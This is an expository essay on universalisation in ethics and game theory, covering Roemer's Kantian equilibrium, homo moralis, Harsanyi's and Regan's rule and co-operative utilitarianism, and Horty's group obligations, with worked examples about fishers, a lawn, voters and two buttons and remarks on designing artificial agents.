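The hook story fixes the group in advance as twenty people at one lake. *What if everybody did that?*, an earlier abstract by Levine, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, universalises over everyone "similarly situated to the actor" without specifying which similarities matter. The 2020 paper also leaves open how to find the principle behind a single act, which is the problem that tailored maxims posed for Kant's test. The two lawn totals could come from the same afternoon, depending on which principle is chosen. If five people are in a hurry and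 a hundred would rather not walk round, "cross when in a hurry" gives +5 and "cross when it is shorter" gives −100.

Even once it is clear who is in the group, an agent has to find out what its members want. John asks each of them, but Karli can't ask a hundred strangers. If she thinks that either five or a hundred would want to cross, the expected universalised total is positive only if she is more than 95% sure that it is five, because 0.95 × 5 roughly equals 0.05 × 100. The formula assumes nᵢ is known, so it can't account for this uncertainty. It also treats each person's wish as fixed, although some people might want to cross only once others had started. Representing that would require a model of strategic choice.

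People seem to make these predictions from whatever information is at hand. *Universalization and the Origins of Fiscal Capacity* (2025) connects universalising with the false consensus effect, people's tendency to project their own behaviour onto others. A walker who wants to cross and assumes that everyone else does too will refuse a crossing that would be harmless even if universalised. Kwon and colleagues found a related bias in the queue videos. People's estimates of what would happen if everyone jumped the queue varied with the outcome for the one character who did, even when the map was the same. An artificial agent that learned to estimate nᵢ from human answers could learn both errors.

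### From a prediction to a reason

Awad, Levine and colleagues (2022), in *When Is It Acceptable to Break the Rules?*, asked 301 people about queue-jumping at a deli, a bathroom and an airport, as a step towards machines that are similarly flexible about rules. They describe the work as descriptive ethics, the study of what people think is right rather than what is right. The formula in the 2020 paper is also descriptive. It gives the probability that a participant approves, so a designer who used it with fitted values of τ and β would build in the leanings of a particular sample of online workers.

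There is still a practical case for building machines that predict what would happen if everyone did the same thing. Machines that work among people have to anticipate what those people will object to, sometimes before any rule exists. MIT News gives the example of masks early in the Covid-19 pandemic, before many local governments required them. *Resource-rational contractualism* offers a broader defence, treating both calculating outcomes and following rules as ways to approximate what everyone would agree to with little computation. If agreement is what makes an act permissible, a quick way of predicting it has some moral authority, but that premise comes from moral philosophy, not from the experiments.

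The participants' verdicts do not supply it either. In the six-level hook experiment, 55% accepted John's plan no matter how many others were interested, so a machine that copied the majority would use the hook every time. A designer who copied the 27% would need a reason to prefer their judgement. Rule utilitarianism and Salomon's account of fairness each provide one. An act-consequentialist could accept every result and still say that the 27% are mistaken, because John's hook harms nobody.

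## Agents in games who choose what they would want all to choose

The participants in the hook experiments judged John as observers, and they knew what everyone else would do. If John and the other nineteen all have to decide how much to fish, the best choice for each depends on what the rest decide. Game theory studies such decisions. A game consists of players, the actions open to each player, and a payoff function that gives each player a number for every joint action.

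### Ten fishers on a lake

Suppose ten fishers share a lake. Fisher i chooses a catch xᵢ and earns xᵢ(110 − X), where X is the total catch. Each unit of fish earns less as the total catch rises, perhaps because fishing a crowded lake takes more fuel.

Game theorists usually look for a Nash equilibrium, a joint action in which no player could gain by changing only their own action. Every player uses act evaluation and counts only their own payoff. A fisher's income stops rising when 110 − X − xᵢ = 0. If all ten catch the same amount x, the condition becomes 110 − 11x = 0, so each catches 10 and earns 10 × (110 − 100) = 100. An extra unit of fish would then bring in about 10, but the fisher's other ten units would each lose 1 in value, so the fisher would gain nothing. The other nine fishers would lose 90 between them, which a self-interested fisher ignores.

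The economist John Roemer proposes a different question for the fishers: how much would I like all of us to catch? Roemer (2018), in *A theory of cooperation in games with an application to market socialism*, defines a simple Kantian equilibrium as a joint action (x*, x*, …, x*) such that, for every player i,

x* is the x that maximises Vᵢ(x, x, …, x)

where Vᵢ is player i's payoff. In the lake game each fisher maximises x(110 − 10x), which is highest at x = 5.5. The total catch is 55, and each fisher earns 5.5 × 55 = 302.5, about three times as much as before. This is not a Nash equilibrium, because a fisher who expected the others to stay at 5.5 could earn about 915 by catching 30.25.

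Roemer's fishers do not care about each other's incomes. Behavioural economists often explain cooperation by adding something to people's preferences, such as a taste for fairness or a "warm glow" from giving, and then computing a Nash equilibrium as usual. Roemer leaves preferences unchanged and changes how people optimise. When all players are alike, the two approaches can give the same result. Ten fishers who each wanted to maximise everyone's total income could also settle on 5.5, and an observer could not tell from their behaviour which kind of fisher they were.

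### Superrationality and other routes to the same choice

The economist Jean-Jacques Laffont had suggested a similar model in the 1970s, in which each agent assumes the others will act as he does and picks the best action for himself on that assumption. *Game-Theoretic Models of Moral and Other-Regarding Agents* (Istrate, 2020) surveys this work for computer scientists and treats Roemer's theory as a development of Laffont's.

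Istrate also compares it with superrationality, an idea from the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter. A superrational player reasons that if there is a correct answer, equally rational players in the same position will all find it. The player therefore considers only the outcomes in which everyone does the same thing, and picks the best one. In the lake game, that again means catching 5.5.

The superrational player predicts what the others will do, which requires evidence. Ten copies of one program would have excellent evidence, but a program that knew nothing about the other nine would have very little. The Kantian optimiser makes no such prediction. In Istrate's notation, its utility for action x is πᵢ(x, x, …, x), where π is the material payoff, so its utility does not depend on what the others actually do.

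According to Istrate, Robert Frank calls this reasoning "voodoo causation" and Jon Elster calls it magical thinking, because the agent seems to believe that its own choice will cause the others to choose the same way. This criticism fits Laffont's version better than Roemer's. An agent can rank actions by what would happen if everyone took them, without expecting that everyone will, just as Salomon can call littering on a clean street unfair. Roemer does want some expectation of cooperation, though. He says that Nash equilibrium is the rational solution for strangers who meet once, and that the Kantian question becomes natural where experience or culture has given people reason to trust each other.

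### Homo moralis

Ingela Alger and Jörgen Weibull (2013) defined an agent between the two extremes, which they called *homo moralis*. When it plays x and its opponent plays y, its utility is

u(x, y) = (1 − k) π(x, y) + k π(x, x)

The number k, between 0 and 1, is the agent's degree of morality. At k = 0 the agent cares only about its actual payoff, and at k = 1 it cares only about the payoff it would get if the other player did the same.

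We can extend the formula to ten fishers by giving weight k to the case where all nine others match one's own catch. Fisher i then maximises

(1 − k) xᵢ(110 − X) + k xᵢ(110 − 10xᵢ)

Setting the derivative to zero when all ten catch the same amount x gives (1 − k)(110 − 11x) + k(110 − 20x) = 0, so x = 110/(11 + 9k).

| Degree of morality k | Catch per fisher | Payoff per fisher |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 100 |
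| 0.1 | 9.2 | 162 |
| 0.25 | 8.3 | 224 |
| 0.5 | 7.1 | 277 |
| 1 | 5.5 | 302.5 |

Fishers who are only partly moral (k = 0.5) still get about 87% of the possible improvement over the Nash equilibrium, because the last reductions in the catch add little to anyone's income.

In other games the agent's behaviour changes abruptly as k rises. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players choose whether to cooperate or defect. They get 2 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect, and a lone defector gets 3 while the other player gets 0. If the opponent cooperates, *homo moralis* values cooperation at 2 and defection at 3(1 − k) + k = 3 − 2k. If the opponent defects, the values are 2k and 1. In both cases cooperation has the higher value once k exceeds one half, and increases in k that stay below one half do not change the agent's choice.

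Alger and Weibull also asked which value of k would survive natural selection. According to the summary of their theorem in *From Outcome-Based to Language-Based Preferences* (2022), evolution leads to a k equal to the index of assortativity, which measures how much more likely agents are to meet their own type than they would be by chance. Suppose a rare type plays x in a population that plays y. If a share σ of its encounters are with its own type and the rest are with the majority, its average payoff is (1 − σ) π(x, y) + σ π(x, x). This is the utility of *homo moralis* with k = σ, so an agent with that degree of morality in effect maximises the success of its own type.

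When agents meet at random the index is zero, and evolution favours the purely selfish type. The model also assumes that agents cannot see what type they have met. The theorem therefore gives a limited reason to expect morality to evolve, and it gives no reason to think that σ is the morally right weight. A designer can set k directly in an artificial agent, and if the agents' opponents are a random mix, the theorem predicts only that selection by payoff would wear the setting down. (Roemer made a stronger claim for games of pure coordination, where he thought Kantians would drive Nash players to extinction. Laslier (2020), in *Do Kantians drive others to extinction*, modelled the dynamics explicitly and found that they do not always do so.)

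### Fishers with different skills

So far all the fishers have been alike. Suppose instead that fishing also takes effort, more for some than for others, so that fisher i earns xᵢ(110 − X) − bᵢxᵢ². Five skilled fishers have b = 1.25 and five unskilled ones have b = 10. A skilled fisher would like everyone to catch 110/22.5, or about 4.9, while an unskilled fisher would like everyone to catch 110/40, or 2.75. No common catch is best for both, so there is no simple Kantian equilibrium.

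Roemer (2010), in *Kantian Equilibrium*, asks a question that they can all answer in the same way: would I like everyone to change their catch by the same factor? A joint action (x₁, …, xₙ) is a multiplicative Kantian equilibrium if, for every player i,

Vᵢ(rx₁, …, rxₙ) is highest at r = 1

Then nobody wants everyone to fish 5% more or 5% less. In the lake, this condition is bᵢxᵢ = 55 − X for each fisher. Skilled fishers catch 8 and unskilled ones catch 1, so X = 45 and both sides equal 10.

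Roemer proves that an equilibrium of this kind, if everyone's action is above zero, is Pareto efficient in games like this one, where each player loses when others do more. Pareto efficient means that no alternative makes somebody better off and nobody worse off. For the fishers, the argument goes like this:

1. Suppose some other set of catches did make somebody better off and nobody worse off.
2. Find the fisher whose catch is the smallest multiple, r, of her catch in the equilibrium.
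3. Now imagine multiplying everyone's equilibrium catch by r. She would catch exactly as much as in the supposed improvement, and nobody else would catch more than they do there.
4. She would therefore do at least as well as in the supposed improvement, and strictly better if anyone else's catch were smaller.
5. If she does strictly better, she prefers scaling everyone by r to the equilibrium. If nobody's catch is smaller, the supposed improvement is itself the equilibrium scaled by r, and whoever gained from it prefers the scaling. Both cases contradict the definition.

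Roemer also defines an additive version, in which nobody wants everyone to add or subtract the same amount. For example, a hunter who would like a two-hour nap asks how he would feel if everyone took one. When hunters share the kill equally, the additive version leads to an efficient outcome, but the multiplicative version does not.

Both tests have a solution for the ten unequal fishers:

| Test | Skilled catch | Unskilled catch | Skilled payoff | Unskilled payoff |
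|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nash | 11.8 | 2.0 | 313 | 42 |
| Multiplicative | 8 | 1 | 440 | 55 |
| Additive | 5.6 | 2.3 | 355 | 110 |

Everyone does better under either Kantian test than in the Nash equilibrium, but the skilled fishers prefer the multiplicative test and the unskilled prefer the additive one. The multiplicative test gives the larger total, 2,475 against about 2,322. The skilled fishers could therefore afford to compensate the others if the rules allowed payments, though Roemer's theory does not require them to.

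Grossly unequal catches can also pass the multiplicative test. In the original lake, with equal fishers and no effort costs, scaling every catch by r gives fisher i an income of rxᵢ(110 − rX). When X = 55, this is highest at r = 1, however the 55 units are divided. If one fisher caught 46 and the other nine caught 1 each, the first would earn 2,530 and the others 55 each, which is less than the 100 they earn when everyone is selfish. Yet none of the nine would want to scale all the catches up or down, because scaling cannot change anyone's share. *A Model for Partial Kantian Cooperation* (2016) points out more generally that Roemer's equilibrium depends on the status quo. Only catches of 5.5 each would pass the additive test.

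Roemer considers the simple version natural, but he does not claim that people naturally think in percentages of each other's effort. He recommends the other two versions as advice, for example to a fishing community. An adviser would have to know the fishers' preferences, unless the community had some process for finding the equilibrium, and Roemer says he doesn't yet understand what that process could be.

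### What everyone should scale

Multiplying everyone's contribution by the same factor requires knowing what counts as the contribution. Itai Sher raised this problem in *Normative Aspects of Kantian Equilibrium* (2020). Renaming the actions in a game can change its Kantian equilibria but not its Nash equilibria.

Sloev and Lianos (2026), in *The Scale of Universalization in Multiplicative Kantian Equilibrium*, illustrate this with two countries that reduce their emissions by q₁ and q₂. Each benefits from the total reduction and pays its own costs of kᵢ(e^qᵢ − 1), where k₁ = 0.2 and k₂ = 0.5, so country 1 can cut emissions more cheaply. "Doing the same" could reasonably mean scaling either the reductions or the money spent on them by a common factor.

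| What the countries scale | Reduction, country 1 | Reduction, country 2 | Payoff, country 1 | Payoff, country 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (Nash) | 1.609 | 0.693 | 1.503 | 1.803 |
| Reductions | 2.154 | 1.560 | 2.190 | 1.834 |
| Spending | 2.231 | 1.464 | 2.033 | 2.033 |

The physical possibilities and their payoffs are the same in every row. Country 1 prefers to scale reductions and country 2 prefers to scale spending, so two sincere Kantians could disagree about what each is obliged to do. The difference disappears in some special cases, such as when identical players all make the same choice, which may be why examples with identical agents tend to hide it.

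The zero point matters as well as the units. *The Full Pareto Frontier as Kantian Equilibria* (Sloev and Lianos, 2026) has players measure their actions from a floor instead of from zero, and proves that a suitable choice of floors turns any efficient outcome in which everyone contributes into a multiplicative equilibrium. For the unequal fishers, the additive solution from the earlier table passes the multiplicative test if we give the skilled a floor of about 3.6 units and the unskilled a floor of about 0.3, and apply the test only to what they catch above their floors. Sloev and Lianos see this as an advantage, since a society can choose floors that suit its idea of fairness and still have efficient cooperation. But the test does not help it choose them.

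Roemer accepts that the description of the actions is part of the model's moral content, according to Sloev and Lianos's account of his reply to Sher, because cooperating in a Kantian way means finding the relevant symmetry in a situation. This is a fair answer to the charge that the theory is arbitrary, but it leaves much of the moral judgement to whoever describes the actions. Singh and Olson faced much the same difficulty with maxims, where the verdict depended on whether Karli was described as crossing "in a hurry" or "when fewer than ten have crossed".

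### Players without matching actions

When the choices are not quantities, nobody can scale them, and it may be unclear which of one player's actions is "the same" as another's. Karli and Jan are going to a concert, and the choice is Bach or Stravinsky. In a game of Roemer's that Istrate discusses, the payoffs are:

- Both at Bach: Karli gets 2 and Jan gets 3.
- Both at Stravinsky: Karli gets 3 and Jan gets 2.
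- Each at their own favourite: 1 each.
- Each at the other's favourite: 0 each.

If "the same" means the same concert, Karli wants both at Stravinsky and Jan wants both at Bach, so there is no simple Kantian equilibrium. If it means "go to your own favourite", the equilibrium is for them to go to different concerts, with a payoff of 1 each. Roemer accepts this solution, but Istrate reasonably objects that both would be better off together at either concert.

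Istrate's alternative is for the players to run the same program instead of taking the same action. Each flips a coin and tells the other the result, and they both go to Bach if the coins match and to Stravinsky if they differ. Each then gets 2.5 on average. A shared program also helps in Hofstadter's "Platonia dilemma", where each of twenty people may send in their name, and a sender wins a prize only if nobody else sends one. If they act independently, the best they can do is each send their name with probability 1/20, and somebody then wins about 38% of the time. If each shares a random number from 0 to 19, they can use the remainder of the sum divided by 20 to select one sender, so somebody always wins.

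The problem of names arises again with programs, because two players could both follow the program "if you are player 1, cooperate; if you are player 2, defect", which would let player 2 exploit player 1. Istrate rules this out by allowing programs to use a player's number only in ways that treat all positions alike. This restriction works only in games that are symmetric enough for the players to trade places. Istrate has no general account of what taking the same course of action would mean for players with different sets of actions, such as a fisher and a factory owner upstream, and concludes that a practical definition covering all games may not exist.

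Even in a symmetric game, two actions can be equally good for all players to choose. If two Kantians choose different ones, they may both do very badly, and the definition gives neither a reason to prefer one action to the other.

### Whether the optimiser is a Kantian

Roemer (2012), in *Kantian optimization*, interprets the Categorical Imperative to mean that one should take those actions that would make the world better, by one's own preferences, if everyone took them. Roemer grants in a footnote that the more general version concerns maxims. The theory differs greatly from Kant's because it tests actions rather than maxims, and uses preference rather than contradiction as the test.

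Suppose a fisher's maxim is to catch 10 units to earn a living. If all ten fishers adopt it, each can still catch 10 and earn 100, so there is no practical contradiction. But a catch of 10 fails Roemer's test because everyone would prefer that all catch 5.5. A catch of 5.6 also fails, since each would earn 302.4 instead of 302.5. Kant's procedure is supposed to rule out some maxims and leave a person free to choose among the rest, whereas a test that requires a maximum usually permits only one action.

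Because actions have no purposes attached, the test also cannot distinguish a fisher who catches 5.5 out of respect for the others from one who catches the same amount to impress a buyer. And a test based on what one would like everyone to do is close to the Golden Rule, which Olson warned against confusing with Kant's formula.

The Prisoner's Dilemma gives the most awkward result. Roemer lets players randomise and finds that the best common strategy is not always full cooperation. Suppose that mutual cooperation pays 0 and mutual defection −0.25, while a lone defector gains 1 and the victim loses 0.5. Under Roemer's formula, each player then cooperates with a probability of 2/3. Both players expect to gain if each defects a third of the time, because a lone defector gains more than the victim loses and each player is equally likely to be in either position. If defecting means breaking a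 promise, Kant would be unlikely to agree with this strategy.

This reasoning would suit a rule utilitarian better. Istrate notes that one can read Kantian equilibria as a form of rule utilitarianism, and calls their connection with Kant's ideas quite loose. When all the players are alike, the common action that is best for each also gives the largest total, so a rule utilitarian choosing one action for everyone would agree with Roemer. When the players differ, the rule utilitarian and Roemer can disagree. In the emissions example, the two Kantian solutions have total payoffs of 4.02 and 4.07, but reductions of about 2.30 and 1.39 give the largest possible total, 4.08.

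In *Response to Braham and van Hees, Sher, Vallentyne, and Laslier* (2020), Roemer concedes that he had been ambiguous about Kantian optimisation. He calls the method Kantian because an agent who follows it changes her action only if she would prefer the outcome in which everyone made the same kind of change. He also recommends it as a way to put fairness into practice, since it treats everyone symmetrically. Universalising in this sense is much less than Kant asked for, but it can determine how much each fisher should catch, which a search for contradictions cannot.

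## Rule utilitarianism as a choice among codes of rules

Each of Roemer's fishers asks what he himself would like all ten to do. A rule utilitarian asks which shared instruction would produce the most welfare for everyone together. Berkeley's two stages then become an optimisation in two steps:

1. From the set C of candidate codes, choose the code c* with the highest value of Σₛ P(s) W(s, c(o₁), …, c(oₙ), z).
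2. Whatever the situation, do what c* directs.

- A code c is a policy, and it may give probabilities instead of definite actions.
- P(s) is the probability of state s, according to the beliefs of whoever chooses the code.
- oᵢ is what agent i observes in that state.
- z is the behaviour of people who do not follow the code, which the calculation holds fixed.
- W is total welfare, averaged over any random choices the code calls for.

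The formula ranks whole codes because rules interact. On the seeded lawn, a rule that lets ten residents cross yields +10, and a rule that lets five couriers cross yields +5. A code containing both lets fifteen people cross, which kills the grass and yields 15 − 200 = −185.

### Harsanyi's voters

The economist John Harsanyi, in *Morality and the theory of rational behaviour*, presents act and rule utilitarianism as the same maximisation problem under different constraints. An act utilitarian takes everyone else's strategy as given. A rule utilitarian chooses a single strategy that all rule utilitarians must use, and takes as given only the strategies of people who are not rule utilitarians. A strategy must also prescribe the same action in any two situations that the agent cannot tell apart. In *Rule Utilitarianism, Equality, and Justice* (1985), Harsanyi adds that the choice is, strictly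 speaking, among comprehensive moral codes.

Harsanyi takes W to be the average of everyone's utility. To compare two moral standards, a person asks which of the resulting societies they would prefer to live in, given an equal chance of occupying any position in it. Harsanyi also derives the formula from axioms. If everyone's personal preferences and a moral judge's preferences are rational in the Bayesian sense, and the judge prefers A to B whenever somebody prefers A and nobody prefers B, then the judge must rank outcomes by a weighted sum of individual utilities. Treating people symmetrically makes the weights equal.

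Harsanyi counts the preferences people would have if they were well informed and reasoned carefully, and he excludes malice, envy and sadism. A designer therefore could not infer these utilities from people's behaviour alone. Harsanyi also adds a value V for being free to choose, so a strategy that falls short of the best by no more than V is still permissible. This makes the theory less strict than Roemer's test, under which a catch of 5.6 failed because 5.5 was very slightly better.

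Harsanyi's main example of coordination is a vote on a measure with 1,000 supporters and 800 opponents. Voting is a minor inconvenience, and the measure needs 801 votes to pass. He gives no values, so suppose that passing the measure is worth 2,000 units in total and that each supporter who votes loses 1 unit.

| What the supporters do | Expected total |
|---|---|
| Nobody votes | 0 |
| Everybody votes | 1,000 |
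| Each votes with a probability of 84% | about 1,159 |
| Exactly 801 vote | 1,199 |

Harsanyi argues that act utilitarians will mostly stay at home, because each knows that a single vote is very unlikely to be decisive. Rule utilitarians will all vote, because they may choose only between "everybody votes" and "nobody votes". He notes that this assumes they cannot randomise. If they can, a code under which each supporter votes with a probability of 84% does better, since the measure still passes more than 99.9% of the time and about 160 people don't have to vote.

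The problem with act evaluation is that it permits every supporter to stay at home, although it does not require this. Every supporter also passes the test if exactly 801 vote, because each of those votes is then decisive and nobody else has a reason to join in.

The blog post *Consequentialism and voting* recalculates another of Harsanyi's examples, in which a measure passes only if all 1,000 supporters vote. Harsanyi says that an act utilitarian will vote only if "reasonably sure" that the other 999 will. But if the measure is worth 2,000 units and each vote subtracts 1, a 1 in 2,000 chance that the others will all vote is enough, because if they do, the act utilitarian's vote secures the full 2,000 units.

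The post also points out that real voters fall ill and forget. If there is more than a 50% chance that somebody will fail to turn up, groups that stay at home do better on average than groups that try to vote. This is a good objection to Harsanyi's conclusion about voting, but a rule utilitarian who knew the odds would choose the code "stay at home". Act utilitarians could be the ones who vote too much. Suppose there is a 30% chance that everybody turns up if they all try. The code "everybody sets out to vote" is then worth about 0.3 × 2,000 − 1,000 = −400. But if the other 999 are going to try, each supporter should too, since a 30% chance of securing 2,000 units is worth far more than the 1 unit lost by voting.

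A commenter on the post points out another arrangement that passes act evaluation. By the commenter's formula, each supporter votes with a probability of about 99.2%, so the chance that the other 999 all vote is exactly 1 in 2,000. Voting and abstaining are then equally good for each supporter. On average 992 people vote, the measure almost always fails, and the expected total is about −991.

Regan (1980), in *Utilitarianism and Co-operation*, discusses a proposal by Peter Singer and others to repair act utilitarianism by giving each participant an equal share of the credit for a joint result. If all 1,000 supporters vote in the original example, each gets credit for 2 units and loses 1 by voting, so under this proposal each should vote. But 199 of those votes are unnecessary, and each of them lowers the real total by 1 unit.

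### Two buttons

Donald Regan gives an example with two agents, Whiff and Poof. Each has a button and must decide whether to push it without knowing what the other will do. The result is worth 10 units if both push, 6 if neither does, and 0 if only one does.

Suppose that neither pushes. If either had pushed alone, the total would have fallen from 6 to 0, so both act rightly by the act-utilitarian standard. They are also blameless if we judge them by their beliefs, provided each thought that the chance of the other pushing was below 37.5%. Yet their total is 4 units lower than if both had pushed. A rule utilitarian compares "push" at 10 with "do not push" at 6, and chooses "push". Randomising doesn't help here as it did with the voters, because any probability of pushing between 0 and 1 leaves a chance that only one of them pushes.

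Act utilitarianism permits the best result, since both agents also act rightly if both push. Regan complains that writers on the subject rarely distinguish whether universal obedience to a theory is compatible with the best result from whether it guarantees that result. In his view, universal obedience to act utilitarianism is compatible with the best result but does not guarantee it.

The rule "push" gives the guarantee but has a different fault. If Poof doesn't push, Whiff gets 0 by following the rule when he could have had 6. Regan therefore looks for a theory that is *adaptable*, meaning that the agents who satisfy it, however many they are, always produce the best result they jointly can, given what everyone else does. He argues that no theory of the form "do the act that …" is adaptable, and the buttons show why:

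1. Suppose neither agent pushes. If both have satisfied the theory, they have produced 6 when they could have produced 10, so the theory is not adaptable.
2. If one of them, say Whiff, has not satisfied it, the theory must have told him to push, because it concerns only acts and he had only one other option.
3. Had Whiff obeyed while Poof still did not push, the result would have been 0. Whiff alone could have produced 6, and the two together could have produced 10, so the theory is not adaptable in this case either.

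Regan's alternative, co-operative utilitarianism, prescribes a way of deciding as well as an act. Each agent identifies the others who are willing and able to cooperate, and does their part in the best plan for that group, given the behaviour of everyone outside it. If Whiff and Poof both do this, they recognise each other and push. *Co-operative Utilitarianism* describes a variation in which Poof has decided, for unrelated reasons, not to push. Whiff works out that Poof is not available to cooperate, so Whiff does not push either.

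The obvious worry is that the idea is circular, because whether Poof is a cooperator depends on whether he would cooperate with Whiff, which depends on whether Whiff is a cooperator. The philosopher Jonathan Harrison dismissed Roy Harrod's earlier version of the idea as circular or self-contradictory, and Regan devotes two difficult chapters and an appendix to showing that it is neither. He also excludes the side effects of the decision procedure when he asks whether a theory is adaptable. An agent that spent an hour identifying cooperators while the building burned down could therefore count as having produced the best result. Regan argues that this exclusion damages his case only slightly.

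Hayward, in *Doing Our “Best”?*, draws a different lesson from cases in which altruists do worse when each follows their own reasons. He argues that utilitarians should give up act utilitarianism and treat both individual reasons and "team-reasons" as fundamental.

### What the pair ought to do

The philosopher John Horty developed a deontic logic in which a group can have an obligation that none of its members has. In *Deontic Logic and Ethics*, Nair (2021) explains the system, which represents the future as a tree of possible histories, each with a numerical value. An agent's action limits which histories remain possible. A group's action is a combination of its members' actions. The logic assumes that no agent's choice removes any option from another agent at the same moment.

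An agent's obligations depend on how its options compare in each possible state, where a state is one combination of actions by the other agents. An option is optimal if no alternative is at least as good in every state and better in some. The agent ought to see to it that A if every optimal option guarantees A.

For Whiff, the states are "Poof pushes" and "Poof does not push". Pushing is better in the first (10 against 0) and worse in the second (0 against 6), so both of Whiff's options are optimal. He is not obligated either to push or to refrain, and neither is Poof. The pair has four joint options, worth 10, 0, 0 and 6. Only the first is optimal, so the pair ought to see to it that both push.

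Nair discusses a similar case by Felix Pinkert. Ann and Ben own factories on the same river. Each employs 100 people, and 100 more live by fishing downstream. If both pollute, the 200 workers keep their livelihoods but the fish die. If only one pollutes, the clean factory goes out of business and the fish still die, which leaves 100 livelihoods. If neither pollutes, all 300 people do well. Ann and Ben together ought not to pollute, but neither has an individual obligation in Horty's logic. If each is going to pollute whatever the other does, act consequentialism even requires each of them to pollute. The results differ because Horty treats the other agent's choice as open even when everyone knows what it will be.

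Two people can each act rightly while together they act wrongly, which may seem contradictory. Derek Parfit compared this to the way each of us may be weak even though we are strong together.

Horty's comparison also avoids the mistake of concluding that somebody ought to gamble because the best possible history is one in which they gamble and win. As Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Agency and Deontic Logic* explains, refraining is better in the states where the gamble loses. The comparison's disadvantage is that it ignores probabilities, so Whiff would still have no obligation to push even if Poof were 99% likely to push.

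An implementation of this logic must keep the states separate. In *A Model for Regulating of Ethical Preferences in Machine Ethics*, Baniasadi, Parent and colleagues adapt it for a knowledge-base system intended for autonomous agents. As printed, their definition prefers one option to another only if every outcome of the first is at least as good as every outcome of the second, whatever the other agents are doing. Suppose that if Whiff pushes, the result is 10 rather than 9 when Poof also pushes, and 2 rather than 1 when Poof does not. Horty's comparison requires Whiff to push, since pushing yields 1 unit more in either case. The simplified definition finds no obligation, because the worst outcome of pushing, 2, is less than the best outcome of not pushing, 9.

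The chapter *Group Oughts* in Horty's book (2001) covers group obligations and how they relate to rule utilitarianism. The two differ in the lawn example. The hundred walkers as a group ought to see to it that exactly ten of them cross, which they can do in about 17 trillion ways, but the logic does not determine which ten. A code has to give the same instruction to everyone who observes the same thing, so it can achieve the group's best result only if the walkers have some way to tell who should cross.

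### The collapse argument

In the 1960s, David Lyons argued that asking "what if everyone did the same?" gives the same verdicts as act utilitarianism once one describes the agent's circumstances fully. A similar argument threatens rule utilitarianism:

1. Take any rule that sometimes forbids the act with the best consequences.
2. Add an exception for exactly those cases.
3. If everyone follows the amended rule, welfare is at least as high as before, because the exceptions apply only where they do good.
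4. Continue until no such cases remain. The best code now requires the best act in every case, which is what act utilitarianism requires.

In the lawn example, "never cross" yields 0 and forbids crossings that would do no harm. Adding an exception gives "cross only if fewer than ten have crossed", which yields +10 if each walker can see a counter. Following the rule is then always permissible under act evaluation. Crossing is at least as good as staying off for the third walker, because if she stays off, a later walker makes the tenth crossing and the final total is still 10. The eleventh walker must stay off because crossing would do 199 units of damage.

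The rule and act evaluation still disagree if somebody has already broken the rule and killed the grass, since a twelfth crossing would then add 1 unit. A further exception, "or if more than ten have crossed", removes the disagreement. It costs nothing if everyone obeys, because the count then never passes ten. (What a code should say about people who disobey is a larger question, which matters once compliance falls below 100%.)

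The argument works in the lawn case because the walkers arrive in order and can see what earlier walkers did. It fails for Whiff and Poof. Adding the exception "unless the other does not push" to the rule "push" avoids the result of 0, but it also means that if neither pushes, both have followed the rule and produced 6. The original rule guaranteed 10 when both obeyed, so step 3 is false. An exception can do good in each case taken separately and still make things worse when everyone adopts it. Regan also rejects Lyons's claim of equivalence and says that Lyons misspecified the agent's circumstances.

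### A lawn without a counter

Now remove the counter, and suppose that walkers cannot see whether anyone else has crossed. The rule about fewer than ten is no longer a candidate, because nobody could tell when it applies. If a code has to treat all the walkers alike, it can only give each of them the same probability p of crossing. Its expected value is

100p − 200 × P(more than ten of the hundred cross)

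The 4% code considered earlier is worth about 3.55, and the best code, with p ≈ 4.1%, is worth about 3.56. These values depend heavily on the beliefs used to calculate them. If there were really two hundred walkers, the same code would kill the grass about 20% of the time and be worth about −32.

Act evaluation doesn't reject this code. Suppose the other ninety-nine walkers follow it. If Karli crosses, she gains 1 unit, but there is a 0.5% chance that exactly ten others cross and her crossing kills the grass. Her expected effect is 1 − 0.005 × 200 = 0, so crossing and staying off are equally good. They must be equally good if p is optimal, because a slightly higher p would improve the code if crossing had a positive expected effect, and a slightly lower p would improve it if the effect were negative.

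The best code passes act evaluation, but so do much worse patterns. If the others each cross with a probability of about 19.5%, the grass will almost certainly die, and the chance that exactly ten others cross is again 0.5%. So Karli is again indifferent, but the expected total is about −179. The pattern in which everybody crosses also passes. Act evaluation can confirm that a walker is doing her part in any of these patterns, but selecting the code worth 3.56 requires comparing the patterns themselves.

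### What people can learn

Rule utilitarians often answer the collapse argument by limiting the candidate codes. A rule that nobody can apply is useless, so the code may refer only to what agents can observe. People must also be able to learn and remember it. Richard Brandt evaluated moral codes partly by whether a society could teach them without too great a burden. Brad Hooker likewise considers the burden of getting each new generation to internalise a code. A code with thousands of exceptions would then rank below a simpler one, even if perfect obedience to the complicated code would have better consequences.

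On the uncounted lawn, the limit on observation excludes some rules, but not tailored ones. Walkers know their own names, so the rule that lets only ten named people cross is still a candidate, and only the effort of making and teaching the list counts against it.

The effort of teaching a code can easily reverse the ranking. The 4.1% code is better than "keep off the grass" by 3.56 units, or less than 0.04 units per person. If learning to cross at random 4.1% of the time takes each of the hundred walkers more effort than that, "keep off the grass" is the better code. A counter is worth installing if the burden of installing it is less than about 6.4 units, the difference between 10 and 3.56. The "keep off the grass" sign may therefore be the best code, although it forbids ten harmless crossings.

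These limits favor simple rules only when learning is hard. A designer can copy a random-number routine or a list of ten names into a hundred robots with almost no effort, so the best code for robots could be much more detailed than the best code for people. If the robots can also exchange messages, they can have a counter too, and their code again agrees with act evaluation wherever they can learn from the count what others have done. But in simultaneous choices like Whiff and Poof's, a shared rule does better than act evaluation however much the agents can remember.

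It is also odd to let the difficulty of teaching a rule decide whether following it is right. Even if Karli can easily learn the 4.1% rule, under the theory she acts wrongly when she follows it, because her neighbours would have found it too hard to learn. Regan avoids this by judging theories only by what happens when agents do what the theories require, not by what happens when people accept them or try to follow them. He leaves difficulties of application to rules of thumb.

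### Rule worship

J. J. C. Smart, who defended act utilitarianism in *Utilitarianism For and Against*, accused rule utilitarians of rule worship. They justify a rule by the welfare it brings, so it seems irrational for them to obey it when they know that breaking it would bring more. If they add an exception for such cases, their theory again begins to collapse into act utilitarianism.

Harsanyi's reply depends on what people expect of one another. An act utilitarian deciding whether to break a promise can count only the damage from that one breach, which Harsanyi agrees usually reduces trust very little. A rule utilitarian also has to consider how people would behave if they knew in advance that the code allowed such breaches.

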